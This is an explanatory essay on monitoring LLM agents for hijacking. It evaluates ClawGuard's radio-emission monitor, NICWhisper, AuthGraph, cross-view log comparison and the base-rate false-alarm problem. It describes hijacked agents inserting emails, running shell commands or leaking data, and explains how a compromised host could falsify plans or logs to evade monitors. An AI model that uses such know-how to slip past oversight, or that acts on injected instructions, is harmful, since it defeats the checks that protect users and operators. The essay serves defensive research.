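A classifier can appear to recognise attacks when it has only learned to recognise the conditions in which they were recorded. For example, if researchers recorded all the benign skills on Monday and all the attacks on Tuesday, after moving a receiver by a centimetre, a classifier could score well by learning the difference between the two days.

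ClawGuard's tests could have this problem. The paper lists separate datasets for benign recordings, which last 8 seconds (31 windows), and attack recordings, which last 20 seconds (79 windows). The classifier receives only one window at a time, so it cannot use the recording's length directly. But the longer recordings may include more time before and after the skill runs, and the final verdict combines a different number of windows for each dataset.

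The researchers normally tested each cycle with a model trained on the others. This is stricter than splitting the recordings at random, because recordings from the same cycle share a temperature and background noise. It doesn't solve the problem if every cycle contains only benign skills or only attacks. The training data would still include other cycles from the test cycle's recording campaign, so the model could learn to tell the two campaigns apart.

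Such differences probably affect the signal, because on the 16 benign skills the features contained about 18 times as much information about the cycle as about the skill. The drift correction should reduce the problem by removing simple differences in level between cycles, but it may leave subtler ones. The researchers report fitting this correction only on training cycles, but the formula also needs an average for the cycle under test, and the paper does not explain where that average comes from.

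The difference in recording length may affect the headline result less than the dataset list suggests. The paper describes the main dataset's recording lengths only as "mixed", but its total size gives a clue. With both receivers running, 8 seconds takes up 640 MB and 20 seconds takes up 1.6 GB. The dataset contains 12,232 recordings totaling 7.82 TB, an average of about 639 MB each. If all 1,650 attack recordings in the main test had lasted 20 seconds and the rest 8 seconds, the total would have been about 9.4 TB. Most of those attack recordings were therefore probably shorter than 20 seconds, unless some lack data from one receiver, though the attack recordings could still come from separate sessions.

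The researchers trained a simple classifier on benign skills from one dataset and attacks from another. It caught none of the 11 attacks. This is evidence against a glaring difference between the datasets, which should have let the classifier catch at least a few. It is only weak evidence about subtler differences, because there were so many more benign recordings that the classifier could reach its 99.3% accuracy by labelling everything as benign.

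The available results do not show how much of the reported separation between benign and attack recordings comes from the attacks themselves. A better test would run benign and attack skills in random order within the same session, keep the recordings equal in length, and measure error rates on recordings from a different day.

### Labels and timing from the host

The researchers also used information that a real defender could not trust. The agent software on the host logged when each skill started and stopped, and the attack programs logged when their malicious part began and ended. The researchers used these times to label the recordings and find when each skill was active.

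Using host data for training is reasonable if the host is known to be clean. Later, though, the monitor has to find the same periods on a host that an attacker may control. Gan and colleagues say that a deployed system would use a trusted copy of the workflow schedule instead of the host's events. But a plan for Alice's task lists four calls without their exact start times. ComposeEmail can start only after the model finishes the summary, and the time this takes varies. ClawGuard would have to find the call boundaries in the radio signal, and the published experiments do not show how well it could do so.

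The classifier learned from examples of the same attack skills that appeared in the tests, so leaving out a cycle does not test whether it can recognise a new attack. Methods that, like EDDIE, look for anything unusual and need no attack examples had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. Normal agent work varies so much that attacks do not stand out.

### Other machines and other days

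ClawGuard was much less successful on a Raspberry Pi. The researchers ran the 22-skill attack list there with the receivers tuned to 248 and 800 MHz. With 155 recordings, the classifier identified skills with a macro-F1 of 0.082, and the uncertainty range included the score expected from guessing. It never correctly identified 14 of the 22 skills. When the researchers trained it on one run and tested it on another, its macro-F1 fell to zero.

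This test was deliberately difficult, had few examples of each skill, and required naming attacks rather than detecting them, so it doesn't prove that emissions from a Raspberry Pi are useless. But performance collapsed between two runs on the same kind of machine, which suggests that a model trained on one run may not work on a later one.

Gan and colleagues acknowledge that ClawGuard transfers poorly between devices and between days unless the defender recalibrates it, and they describe their work as a feasibility study on one device. A company with hundreds of computers would need to select carriers and collect training examples for each type of machine, and perhaps repeat the work after moving a receiver or changing the room around it. The researchers suggest using ClawGuard with rack-mounted industrial gateways, but their tests covered a laptop and a Raspberry Pi. Other computers in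 the rack would add signals unrelated to the agent.

### Other physical monitors in 2026

No independent group seems to have repeated the ClawGuard experiments by late 2026, and the paper does not link to its recordings. But related work from the same year suggests which parts of the idea are likely to work.

*What's Your NIC Whispering?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes NICWhisper, a monitor that measures a network card's electromagnetic emissions. A magnetic probe close to the card makes one-second recordings, and a small neural network sorts them into eight classes. One class is normal use of a website, and the other seven are hostile activities such as flooding the site with requests or scanning it for weaknesses.

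NICWhisper avoids two of ClawGuard's problems. Its normal class is active browsing and downloads, not an idle machine, and normal traffic continues during the attacks. Wang and colleagues also kept each recording session entirely within the training, validation or test data. NICWhisper's macro-F1 was 80.67%, where guessing would score about 12.5%. The same predictions gave an AUC of 0.985 for separating normal use from attacks. This is close to ClawGuard's headline figure and comes from a better described test, although NICWhisper detects attacks on a web server, not changes to an agent's workflow.

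Further tests covered changes that a deployed monitor would face. Macro-F1 averaged 85.0% when the attacker used a tool missing from the training data, and 70.6% when the attack had unfamiliar settings, such as a different speed or number of simultaneous requests. On four network cards absent from the training data, macro-F1 averaged 69.5%, rising to 79.4% after retraining with 10% of the new card's training data. Retraining on a small amount of data from new hardware may therefore recover much of the loss.

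The score was still 79.8% when the signal was 100 times as powerful as the added noise, but it fell to 39.0% when the signal was only ten times as powerful. The tests used artificial noise and a fixed probe, so performance in a busy server room remains uncertain.

Bae and colleagues used finer equipment to monitor each core of a Raspberry Pi 4B separately. They trained their system only on normal activity, which was four small programs running simultaneously, and then ran a file-search command as the abnormal activity. With results averaged over 15 milliseconds, the AUC was above 0.995 on every core. Unlike ClawGuard's attempts at anomaly detection, this worked without examples of attacks.

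However, the conditions were much easier. The processor ran at a fixed 600 MHz, the normal programs were few and known in advance, and there was only one kind of abnormal activity. The method also needs an open case and very precisely positioned probes. Bae and colleagues intend it for fixed-purpose equipment, such as drones and communication systems, and exclude laptops.

The table shows how the five monitors handled attacks absent from their training data. The figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the monitors.

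| Monitor | What it measures | Needs attack examples for training? | Result on attacks missing from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WattsUpDoc | Power at the wall socket | Yes | 84.2% and 91.3% accuracy on two devices |
| EDDIE | Emissions from a processor | No | Detected injected bursts of a few milliseconds |
| ClawGuard | Emissions from a whole computer | Yes | Not reported |
| NICWhisper | Emissions from a network card | Yes | Macro-F1 of 85.0% for new tools and 70.6% for new settings, with familiar types of attack |
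| Bae and colleagues' prototype | Emissions from each processor core | No | AUC above 0.995 for one program |

Physical monitoring appears to work best when the machine has a narrow job or the monitor only has to detect something specific. Monitoring an agent's host often meets neither condition, although a company could run an agent on a dedicated machine with a few tools. In ClawGuard's tests, the classifier did much better with three benign skills than with 16.

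Gan and colleagues also accept that an attacker who knows about the monitor may be able to adapt to it, and they did not measure how well it would work against such an attacker. Researchers have begun to collect data for such tests on AI hardware. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) comes with a dataset of power measurements from an NVIDIA H200, a processor used for training and running AI models. The dataset contains 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings, each five seconds long, from 17 open models and 25 other kinds of work. A similar dataset for agents would need ordinary tool calls as well as attacks, recorded on several machines and over many days.

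## Checking the planned workflow against what was observed

To decide whether an agent was hijacked, a defender compares the monitor's records with the workflow the agent should have carried out. A mismatch may mean a hijack, but the monitor may also have misread a call, or the agent may have had a good reason to change its plan. Since hijacks are rare, even a low rate of innocent mismatches can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

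### Edit distance

The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of items that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. In a weighted edit distance, each change has its own weight, and the distance is the lowest total weight. Gan and colleagues propose this measure for ClawGuard, which would raise an alarm if the distance exceeded a threshold δ.

Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* planned calls and the first *j* observed ones. A program starts with *D*(0, 0) = 0 and works through the two sequences, taking the cheapest of three options each time:

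- *D*(*i*−1, *j*) plus the cost of removing planned call *i*
- *D*(*i*, *j*−1) plus the cost of adding observed call *j*
- *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1) plus the cost of replacing planned call *i* with observed call *j*, which is zero if they match

Suppose every change costs 1 and a hijacker adds a shell command to Alice's task:

```
planned:   OpenFile →            Summarize → ComposeEmail → SendEmail
observed:  OpenFile → RunShell → Summarize → ComposeEmail → SendEmail
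```

One addition makes the sequences match, so the distance is 1. If the hijacker instead changes the recipient from Bob to a stranger, the same four calls run in the same order, so the distance is 0 and no threshold will detect the change.

A defender can fix this by treating "SendEmail to Bob" and "SendEmail to a stranger" as different items, which makes the distance 1. But this requires a monitor that records the recipient, such as a tool gateway or the mail server.

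Gan and colleagues would set the weights according to how easily ClawGuard confuses two skills. For example, if the classifier often mistook a file backup for log compression, replacing one with the other would carry a low weight. This would reduce false alarms but also make a real substitution between those two skills harder to detect.

Edit distance works best when there is one correct sequence. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses rules instead. It adapts this approach from process mining, which compares event logs with models of a workflow. In one example, the agent must search before it answers, must call a file-reading tool, and may mention only entities that appear in a tool's results. Any sequence that meets the rules passes, so the agent can read an extra file without causing an alarm, but it could also send an extra email unless a rule forbade it.

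### The effect of recognition errors

A monitor that infers calls from indirect signals will sometimes misread them. If it identifies each call correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of reading a legitimate four-call run without error is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

For a run of 20 calls, the chance is only 12%. ClawGuard's published results for 16 skills are far below 90% accuracy per call.

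Errors may not be independent, because a change in temperature could affect a whole recording and cause several errors in the same run. Depending on how often errors occur together, the share of four-call runs without an error could be from 60% to 90%.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets some attacks through. The table assumes 90% accuracy, independent errors and a monitor that always counts the calls correctly.

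| Rule | Legitimate runs that raise an alarm | Runs with an added shell call that raise an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm if the distance is above 0 | 34% | 100% |
| Alarm if the distance is above 1 | 5% | About 34% |
| Alarm if the distance is above 1, with additions and removals costing 2 | 5% | 100% |

The last rule works well because misreading a call replaces one item with another, whereas the attack adds an item. It would do much worse against a hijacker who replaced SendEmail with a different call, since that would look like a single misread call. It would also lose much of its advantage if the monitor sometimes missed a call or split one call into two.

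### Where a trustworthy plan comes from

ClawGuard's threat model assumes that the defender has a trusted copy of the plan, made from the original task description and stored where the host cannot change it. It does not explain how to produce a plan for a task whose steps depend on what the agent finds.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, which creates a plan using only the user's request and the list of available tools. For each important argument, the plan specifies where the value may come from. In Alice's task, the address for SendEmail would have to come from her request.

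AuthGraph compares the agent's calls with the plan using three checks:

1. If the agent has finished the plan and calls a tool outside the authorised set, a program blocks the call.
2. If a call does not match the current step, a language model decides whether it is a harmless extra step, an acceptable omission or a suspicious action. Tools in the authorised set skip this check.
3. For each important argument, the checker looks for the value in its permitted source. If it must appear word for word in a tool's result, a program searches the original text first and asks a language model only if it finds no match.

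The last check can detect a changed recipient even when the sequence of calls is correct. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, while task completion without an attack fell from 79% to 76%. Removing the argument check raised the attack success rate to 18%. AuthGraph took nearly twice as long as an undefended agent and used about four times as many tokens.

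Wang and colleagues say injected text cannot influence the plan because the planner never reads tool results. This is true only if the tool list can be trusted, which they assume. A malicious tool description like those in the ToolHijacker experiments could reach the planner. The tests relied on the benchmarks' own attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well AuthGraph would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

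Expected behaviour can also be learned from earlier runs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records where each argument came from in known legitimate runs and blocks actions that fall outside those patterns. A language model decides unclear cases. This approach needs no plan, but an unusual legitimate task may look like an attack, and a hijacked run among the examples could make the attack look normal.

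### When the agent has to change its plan

A fixed plan can fail even without an attack. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that collects sales figures from a billing service whose interface has changed. If it must follow its original plan, the agent may repeat the failed request indefinitely. A useful agent would read the new documentation and adjust the plan, but an attacker who can alter the documentation may then influence what the agent does next.

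AuthGraph's results suggest that this flexibility matters a great deal. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, GPT-4o completed 53% of tasks without a defence and 51% with AuthGraph. CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, completed none. These figures come from AuthGraph's own developers, who have an interest in the comparison, but the test setup is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

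AuthGraph's planner marks in advance the steps after which the plan may change and lists the tools each change may use. After a marked step, the planner reads the tool's result, including any hidden instructions, but a program rejects new steps that use tools outside the list. If Alice's request permits more emails, an attacker may still be able to add one.

*Kaer* (2026) restricts changes further. Its system starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when part of the task fails. An agent can report the failure only in a fixed vocabulary. It might be able to report that a file is missing, for example, but could not add an instruction to send a different file to a stranger. The planner then repairs the unfinished parts of the task using a fixed set of operations.

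If the host sends revised plans to the outside monitor, an attacker who controls the host can add RunShell to both the plan and the run, and the distance between them will be zero. The planner that approves changes therefore has to run elsewhere, or Alice has to approve them from another device. The monitor should also reject any revision that arrives after the calls it covers, because a compromised host could write a plan to match what it had already done.

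### Poisoned plans

If the plan is already wrong, a perfect match only shows that the agent followed it. As with CaMeL, a malicious package could change Bob's address before the monitor stores its copy.

AuthGraph's argument check would also accept a false entry in a staff directory that the plan trusts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and exclude such attacks from their threat model.

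Some protection is possible without a correct plan. Alice can confirm the recipient on her phone before the agent starts, and the company can forbid emails to outside addresses whatever the plan contains. Neither method would detect a false bank account number in the summary.

### Comparing the host's account with an outside record

A defender can also compare two accounts of the same events. This method, called cross-view comparison, can reveal tampering even when there is no planned workflow to check against.

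*Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool for finding malware that hides files on Windows computers. The tool asks the operating system for a list of files, then reads the disk's index directly. Malware has probably hidden any file that appears only in the index. The paper cites earlier advice to do a similar check on Unix by comparing the output of two commands that should list the same files.

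GhostBuster found the files hidden by all ten file-hiding programs tested, although the programs used six different techniques. However, malware with enough control could interfere with both readings if GhostBuster took them on the infected system. Wang and colleagues therefore also restarted the computer from a clean CD and read the disk from there.

The GhostBuster researchers describe a dilemma for malware, which can be detected whether or not it hides its files. In a test with Hacker Defender, a program that hides files, an antivirus scanner missed the malware despite having the right signatures. When the researchers ran GhostBuster inside the scanner, it found the hidden files. If the malware had left its files visible, the scanner would have recognised them.

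An attacker who adds an email to Alice's run faces a similar choice:

| What the attacker does to the host's log | What the mail server's log contains | What the defender can find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the extra email in it | Two emails | Both logs differ from the plan |
| Deletes the extra email | Two emails | The host's log differs from the server's |
| Replaces the stranger's address with Bob's | An email to the stranger | The addresses differ |

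Deleting the log entry strengthens the case against the host, because an ordinary mistake by the agent would not explain the missing record. The comparison still works only if the attacker's action leaves a record outside the host. If the attacker only deletes Alice's local files, the mail server has no record of it. The two logs will also agree if the agent emails the wrong person and records it accurately, so cross-view comparison does not replace checking against the plan.

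### Innocent mismatches

Two accurate records can disagree because they describe different moments. GhostBuster, which compares two readings to find hidden files, produced no false alarms when both readings were taken on the running computer. Restarting from a CD left a longer gap between readings, during which ordinary programs created log files and temporary files. Most machines then had two or fewer false alarms, and one had seven. When Wang and colleagues compared two readings of the same virtual disk image, there were no false alarms.

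An agent host's log can differ from the mail server's log for harmless reasons. The server may accept an email several minutes after the host queues it, or receive it twice because the first confirmation got lost and the host sent it again. One address in the host's log may be a mailing list, which the server expands into 20 recipients. If Alice sends an email from her phone using the same account, the server's log will contain an entry that the host's log lacks.

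A separate credential for each run would exclude Alice's phone, and a shared message identifier would help match delayed or repeated emails. The defender should also wait a few minutes before treating a missing entry as suspicious, but waiting will not help if the host loses log entries when it is busy.

### One hijack in 10,000 calls

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and one of them is hijacked. ClawGuard's main test reported a false-positive rate of 1.16% and detected every attack. If those rates applied to each call, the company could expect

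9,999 × 0.0116 ≈ 116 false alarms

and one true alarm. Less than 1% of alarms would be genuine. This is the base-rate problem, in which a test with a low error rate is usually wrong when it raises an alarm, because the thing it tests for is so rare.

In general, if π is the share of calls that are hijacked, the share of alarms that are genuine is

π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. For half the alarms to be genuine in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, even with perfect detection.

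In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this calculation to a small computer network with two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He cited research on industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

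Axelsson also noted that the result depends on what counts as one event. ClawGuard's false-alarm rate is per recording, not per tool call. A receiver making back-to-back 20-second recordings would produce 4,320 a day and about 50 false alarms, however many tool calls the agent made.

Recent tests show that agent monitors with good AUCs can still raise mostly false alarms when hijackings are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then tested a detector with an AUC of 0.879. When 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. An LLM-based monitor had an AUC of 0.930 on another benchmark, but fewer than 10% of its alarms would have been genuine at the same attack rate.

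How often an alarm is genuine also depends on the kind of legitimate work the agents do. Abbasi and colleagues found that changing the proportion of hard-to-classify legitimate runs moved the share of the first detector's alarms that were genuine between 3.9% and 11.7%. A false-positive rate measured on easy tasks may therefore greatly underestimate the rate at a company whose agents do unusual work.

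*StepShield* (2026) reports a better result, with about 60% of one monitor's alarms genuine when 8.1% of runs were rogue, a base rate it calls realistic. If only one run in 10,000 were hijacked, the same detection and false-positive rates would produce almost 600 false alarms for every true one.

A company can raise the threshold until its staff can handle the alarms, but it will then miss more attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a complete detection system that used Google's Gemini model to sort alerts produced 5.8 false positives a day and kept 61% of attacks. In three new test environments, it kept 57%.

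### Requiring two monitors to agree

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when two monitors flag the same call. Suppose each has a 1% false-positive rate and detects 90% of hijacks. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of legitimate calls, but both will detect only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of hijacks.

The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 calls. In the row with a shared cause, an ordinary event, such as a software update, sets off both monitors on 0.2% of legitimate calls.

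| Rule | False alarms a day | Chance of detecting the hijack | Share of alarms that are genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor raises an alarm | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Both agree, with independent errors | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Both agree, with a shared cause of false alarms | 21 | 81% | 4% |
| Either raises an alarm, with independent errors | 199 | 99% | 0.5% |

A shared cause of error that affects one call in 500 removes most of the benefit of using two monitors. An outdated plan could have this effect, because both monitors would flag the same legitimate change. A poisoned plan is worse, because both would miss the same hijack.

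Two checks by language models can also share errors. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes tests in which a second run checks an answer based on corrupted tool results. The paper notes that seeing the first answer can help focus the second run's check but can also anchor it to the mistake. A run without that answer should be more independent, although it may still use the same bad data.

Requiring two monitors to agree before accepting an alarm is a bad rule when one of them cannot detect the attack. ClawGuard cannot identify an email's recipient, so requiring it to agree with the mail server would discard the server's correct alarm about an email addressed to a stranger. The defender should combine monitors only for forms of hijacking that both can detect. For other forms, it is better to use one reliable record and investigate its alarms separately.

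### Which monitors can reveal each form of hijacking

The table uses the same examples as before and assumes that the plan is correct. Kernel probes help here only while the kernel is intact, or if copies of their records left the host before the attack. All normal tool calls pass through the tool gateway, and the network gateway does not decrypt traffic. "In principle" means that the activity might change the radio signal, but nobody has shown that ClawGuard can recover the workflow reliably enough to detect that activity.

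| Form | Kernel probe | Network gateway | Tool gateway | Mail server | ClawGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion: a second email | Yes | Perhaps, as an extra connection | Yes | Yes | In principle |
| Omission: no summary | Perhaps | Perhaps, from the amount of data | Yes | Yes, if it checks the message | In principle, if the model runs on the host |
| Substitution: a public post replaces the email | Yes | Yes, if the website is unfamiliar | Yes | Yes, because the email is missing | In principle |
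| Reordering: the email contains the whole document | Perhaps | Perhaps, from the amount of data | Yes | Yes, if it checks the message | In principle |
| Branch injection: a password search and upload | Yes | Yes, for an unfamiliar address | Only if the branch uses tool calls | No | In principle |
| Parameter manipulation: a stranger's address | If the mail program receives the address as an argument | No | Yes | Yes | No |
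| Tool-result poisoning: a false account number | No | No | Only with a trusted source to compare | Only with a trusted source to compare | No |

The tool gateway covers the most forms of hijacking because it records the order and arguments of tool calls. A defender still needs the network gateway for uploads that malicious code makes without a tool call.

### When to block and when to review

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine and on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the chance that it is genuine, *L* the loss that blocking would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping legitimate work, blocking is worthwhile when

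*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

With 116 false alarms for every true one, blocking is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 116 times *C*. If Alice loses five minutes to each wrongly blocked email, the leak would have to do more harm than the loss of about ten hours of work. Leaking a confidential document could easily do that much harm. But if Alice has to approve dozens of harmless emails a day, she will probably stop reading the warnings, and the calculation will no longer hold.

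Automatic blocking is easiest to justify when a call breaks an explicit rule and the agent can try again. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), an agent tried to skip a mandatory check. The system rejected the call before it ran and returned a list of permitted actions, and the agent corrected itself. When the agent can retry like this, an incorrect block may require only another model call.

Blocking every departure from a formal specification can be much more disruptive. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks but also raised alarms on 29.3% of legitimate runs. The paper itself is about information that changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it, and many such changes are harmless.

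For Alice's agent, a reasonable policy would be:

| Alarm | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The tool gateway receives an email to a forbidden address | Block the call |
| A payment or email uses an argument from an unexpected source | Hold the call until Alice approves it |
| The mail server has an email that is missing from the host's log after the waiting period | Suspend the agent's credential, preserve the records and investigate |
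| Network traffic goes to an unfamiliar address | Block it if the agent has a fixed list of destinations; otherwise review it |
| The observed sequence differs by one call that the monitor may have misread | Review it alongside another record |
| ClawGuard alone raises an alarm | Review it, and hold only payments or other actions that are hard to reverse |

The mail server's alarm arrives too late to recall the email, but suspending the credential can stop the next one. A company that cannot tolerate even one leak therefore needs the tool gateway to check the recipient before the email goes out.
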